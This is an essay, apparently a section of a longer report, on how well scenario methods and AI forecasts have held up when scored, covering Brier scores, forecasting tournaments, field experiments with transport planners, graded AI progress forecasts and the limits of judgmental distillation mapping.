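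The attention AI 2027 received is not evidence that it is accurate. Most of it came in 2025, before anyone could score more than a few of the predictions, and the authors had chosen to write a story partly because people find stories more compelling than abstract arguments. In 2025, an official who was persuaded by the race ending had no better evidence for it than one who read the supporting forecasts and remained doubtful. The published gradings are more useful to governments because they show which predictions failed by their stated dates, and officials can use them to revise their plans without accepting the whole story.

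## How scenario methods and AI forecasts have done when checked

Kokotajlo and his co-authors could grade AI 2027 because it contained dates and numbers. Most scenario work contains neither, and people who ask whether it succeeded may have quite different questions in mind:

| Question | Data needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Were the stated probabilities and dates accurate? | Many precise forecasts with known outcomes, scored by a fixed rule | Transformative AI arrives at most once |
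| Did the set of scenarios contain what happened? | Scenarios published in advance, and a rule for what counts as a match | A wide enough set always contains it |
| Did the users make better decisions? | Similar people who decided without scenarios, and a way to judge decisions | Long-range decisions take decades to play out and depend partly on luck |

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. The fire imagined in a fire drill almost never breaks out, but staff who have practised may still get out faster in a real fire. A good warning can even turn out inaccurate because people acted on it, as when officials read a scenario about a cyberattack and fix the weakness in time to prevent it.

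Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. They take the gap between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), square each gap, and add the squares. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5. A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

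Hardly anyone has properly tested coverage, meaning whether a set of scenarios includes what actually happens. GO-Science replaced its first scenarios within three years, after AI had advanced beyond the slowest of them, but it had nothing to compare them with. Five yes-or-no uncertainties give 32 combinations, so five scenarios chosen at random would include the right one 16 percent of the time. A scenario method would have to beat that figure across many subjects, and it should also beat five scenarios that a few well-informed people could write in an afternoon.

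### Scenarios and accuracy

The best-known warning about scenarios comes from Philip Tetlock, who found that working through them inflated the probabilities experts gave, because imagining in detail how something could happen makes it seem more likely. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes his 2005 study, which ran for almost 20 years, as the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of his book of the same name, experts rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

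Imagining specific ways an event could happen can make it seem more likely. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2035. A facilitator then asks her to consider four routes in turn and say how likely each is to get there first by that date. She answers 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent, which adds up to 70 percent, although she has learned nothing new. Mapping workshops carry the same risk, because building an event tree requires people to imagine how something could come about. Experts in judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) may also read scenarios before they give dates. A facilitator can at least check that the probabilities for the separate routes are consistent with the overall estimate.

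A large randomised experiment had more favourable results. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, which covers the first year of the tournament in which they identified their superforecasters. They randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training, and to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid errors such as giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

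Participants answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. These are the Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month, averaged over the three ways of working (lower is better):

| Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
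| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped overall, but nearly all of the gain came in the first week. Perhaps imagining alternatives is most useful before much news has come in. Probability training helped throughout, and the researchers dropped scenario training in the second year. The result is compatible with Tetlock's, since the course warned people about the kind of inflation he had found. It is weak evidence about using scenarios to forecast AI ten years ahead, because the questions stayed open for 102 days on average and the participants didn't draw causal maps.

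Planners also hope that seeing several futures will make people less sure of any one of them, but the evidence is mixed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only two earlier experiments on the question, both with students. In one, by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, but the study had no control group. In the other, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, asked psychology students for forecasts up to 50 years ahead on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

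Two other findings are relevant to JDM, in which experts give whole probability distributions. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Asking people to estimate the likelihood of every possible outcome usually increased their overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence. Predicting sports results is very different from forecasting AI, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a full distribution is more cautious than a single date. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand and a stock index, assuming a best or worst case. Their forecasts for one case depended on whether they had also seen the opposite one. An expert's date for a technology under one scenario may likewise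 depend on which other scenarios the facilitator provides.

### Did planners decide better?

Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments with transport experts, who were helping American public agencies choose freight investments for the next 30 years. The organisers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the types of employer. In the morning, groups of experts discussed their own scenario and judged which roads, railways or ports would be useful in it. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared results. The experts answered the same questionnaire before the workshop, after the single scenario and after the full set.

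At an ocean port, experts' average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means certain, but 69 percent of the individual judgments had changed. After seeing one scenario, experts tended to shift towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in the scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were against it. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgments about half as often as the average.

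In the third experiment, at a federal agency, answers shifted towards flexibility. The share favouring committing to specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent.

None of the experiments had a control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. Some people would have changed their answers just because they were asked twice, and there is no way to tell how many. The statistical tests in the third experiment also treat 351 answers as independent, although they came from 27 people who each answered for 13 types of infrastructure. The shift towards flexible plans was probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the tests suggest.

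A flexible plan is not always better. An agency that keeps its options open may avoid building a useless port, or it may pay more later for a port it should have started at once, and it would take decades to find out which. Phadnis and colleagues also mention an experiment in which scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded and more satisfied with their own decisions. In a separate study, firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may have more time and money for planning.

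For AI, there is even less evidence about decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's April 2026 review, describes wargames from 2024 in which the policies players recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The wargames didn't show whether any of those recommendations were good.

### Ten likely steps

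If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If each step is 90 percent likely, the chance rises to about 35 percent. It reaches 50 percent only when each step is about 93 percent likely.

The steps in a real story usually depend on one another. If a single cause, such as continued investment, decided all ten steps, the chance of the whole story could be as high as 80 percent. Authors can account for this by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A scenario map also contains more than one route, so an outcome can be fairly likely even if each route to it is unlikely. With five independent routes that each have an 11 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 43 percent.

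Defenders of scenarios reply that they never meant them as estimates of probability. Military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and the RAND review recommends using AI forecasts the same way, to choose which futures to prepare for.

This is a fair defence of the UK government's scenarios, which carry no likelihoods, but not of a JDM map, whose purpose is to produce dates, or of AI 2027, whose stated goal was predictive accuracy. Readers also adjust their expectations even when an author gives no probabilities. The transport experts moved towards whatever suited the scenario they had received by chance. Scenarios without probabilities must still pass the tests of coverage and of decisions, and there is little evidence that they do.

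### How forecasts about AI have done

Researchers can now score many short-term AI forecasts, and most of the recent ones underestimated the speed of progress. The RAND review describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, was in the far upper tail of what forecasters had predicted. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus did best. Professional superforecasters did worst, and they still underestimated progress in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

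The pattern continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of an expert panel. These are some of the results:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
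| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour tasks in 80% of attempts by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 (median): AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |
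| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

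He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, but it looks tiny on a chart.

Forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low partly because the same acceleration drove all three, so a dozen misses may count as evidence for only two or three independent ones. Todd had also given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by the end of 2027. He calls that estimate "woefully off" and says one reason is that he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast.

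Simple trend forecasts also underestimated progress, though by less. In December 2025, METR put AI's time horizon on software tasks at nearly five hours. At the long-run rate of doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 15 hours by November 2026. METR then reported up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

Surveys about AGI cannot be scored yet, but their forecasts can be compared over time. According to the RAND review, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys taken in 2022 and 2023. If such intelligence arrives at all, at least one of those medians will be wrong by more than six years. The survey date for full automation of labour moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

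The most visible early predictions about AI were far too optimistic. A study of 95 past predictions, cited in the RAND review, found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier failed predictions. Bold public claims still tend to come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among five settled claims, but its sample is tiny and hand-picked. One of the misses was a prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code, a share Anthropic reported for its own code in September 2026. Progress was also slower overall than AI 2027 predicted, running at roughly three quarters of the predicted pace by July 2026.

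### What late inputs do to a map

A JDM map calculates the dates of distant technologies from forecasts of nearer ones, so errors in those forecasts carry over to the later dates. In the earlier example, experts expected technology A in 2, 4 or 6 years and technology B in 3 or 5, and a third technology needed both plus one more year. Suppose A and B actually take only 60 percent of the expected time, and the last step still takes a year.

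| | Map's forecast | With A and B arriving sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Average arrival of the third technology | 5.8 years | 3.9 years |
| Chance of arrival within four years | 17% | 67% |

The average moves by less than two years, but the chance of an early arrival quadruples. A government that decided to wait based on the 17 percent figure would have made a serious mistake because of an error in the inputs, even though every arrow on the map was correct.

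An error shared by every step adds up over a long chain. For example, five consecutive steps might each be forecast to take three years, for a total of 15. If the errors are independent and typically about one year in either direction, they partly cancel, and the total will typically be off by a little over two years. If every step is forecast one year too long for the same reason, the total is off by five. Adding more experts won't help if they all share the bias. Faster AI research could also shorten the later steps more than the earlier ones, which would make the most distant dates on the map the least accurate.

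The right correction depends on the node, so multiplying the time to every node by 0.6 would not work. Forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, somewhat underestimated revenue, and were right that employment would not have changed much. A map that included both "AI proves major theorems" and "AI causes mass unemployment" would need a large correction for the first and perhaps none for the second. It makes sense to score the near nodes as they come due and revise the forecasts that depend on the same causes. AI is moving so fast that the yearly round Gruetzemacher proposed would leave the map wrong for months at a time.

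### Gaps in the methods

The RAND review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of its text, with researchers directing and checking the work. Its main criticism is that AGI forecasts can't be checked the way forecasts in older fields can. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, while AGI forecasters have no resolved cases, and skill on short, clear questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Nobody knows whether to trust AI researchers for their knowledge of the technology or superforecasters for their forecasting skill. In one tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Combining their views into a single map could easily hide this disagreement.

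The most influential models of AI timelines come from single teams or individuals, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. One well-known model estimates how much computation AGI needs from comparisons with the human brain, and modest changes to its assumptions move its forecast by decades. JDM has been checked even less. Gruetzemacher planned to score its early targets but appears never to have published any results.

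The measurements are also unreliable. AI systems soon reach the top scores on most tests, and some have seen the questions in training. Todd's clearest example of a forecast that was too slow uses FrontierMath, a mathematics test. OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. The doubt hardly matters in mathematics any more, because AI has since solved open problems whose answers nobody had. In fields without such problems, test scores may still overstate the ability they are supposed to measure.

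The review proposes several remedies that would help people who map scenarios, including frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, teams that try to break the leading models, and a public record of each model's assumptions. Another is to ask more conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy, because officials can't tell from a probability alone what effect their choices would have.

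The review is less convincing when it treats the general move towards earlier dates as strong evidence because surveys, markets and models all show it. The people behind these methods read the same news and often each other's work, so the results are not independent confirmations, though their agreement may be justified.

### Has a map ever beaten a simple forecast?

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between a scenario map and a simpler forecast of the same AI target, and the RAND review doesn't report one. The closest is a comparison of revenue forecasts, which uses a single story, AI 2027, rather than a map. AI 2027 forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for two companies was also too low, but the targets and dates differ, so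 this doesn't show which method was better.

A proper comparison would take a lot of experts' time. Mellers and colleagues needed more than 1,000 people to compare scenario training with no training, and they found a small difference. Each mapping workshop produces only one map, so the sample size would be the number of workshops, not participants. Comparing ten scenario network workshops with ten groups that spent the same time on ordinary forecasts would take 4,800 to 6,400 hours of experts' time and might still miss a modest benefit.

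Testing students would cost less, and testing language models would cost even less. The RAND review cites a projection that language models would match superforecasters on short-term questions around late 2026. Researchers could give thousands of copies of a model the same questions about the coming year and have half of them draw a causal map first. The result might not apply to people, but it would be the first evidence on whether drawing a causal map makes forecasts about AI more accurate.
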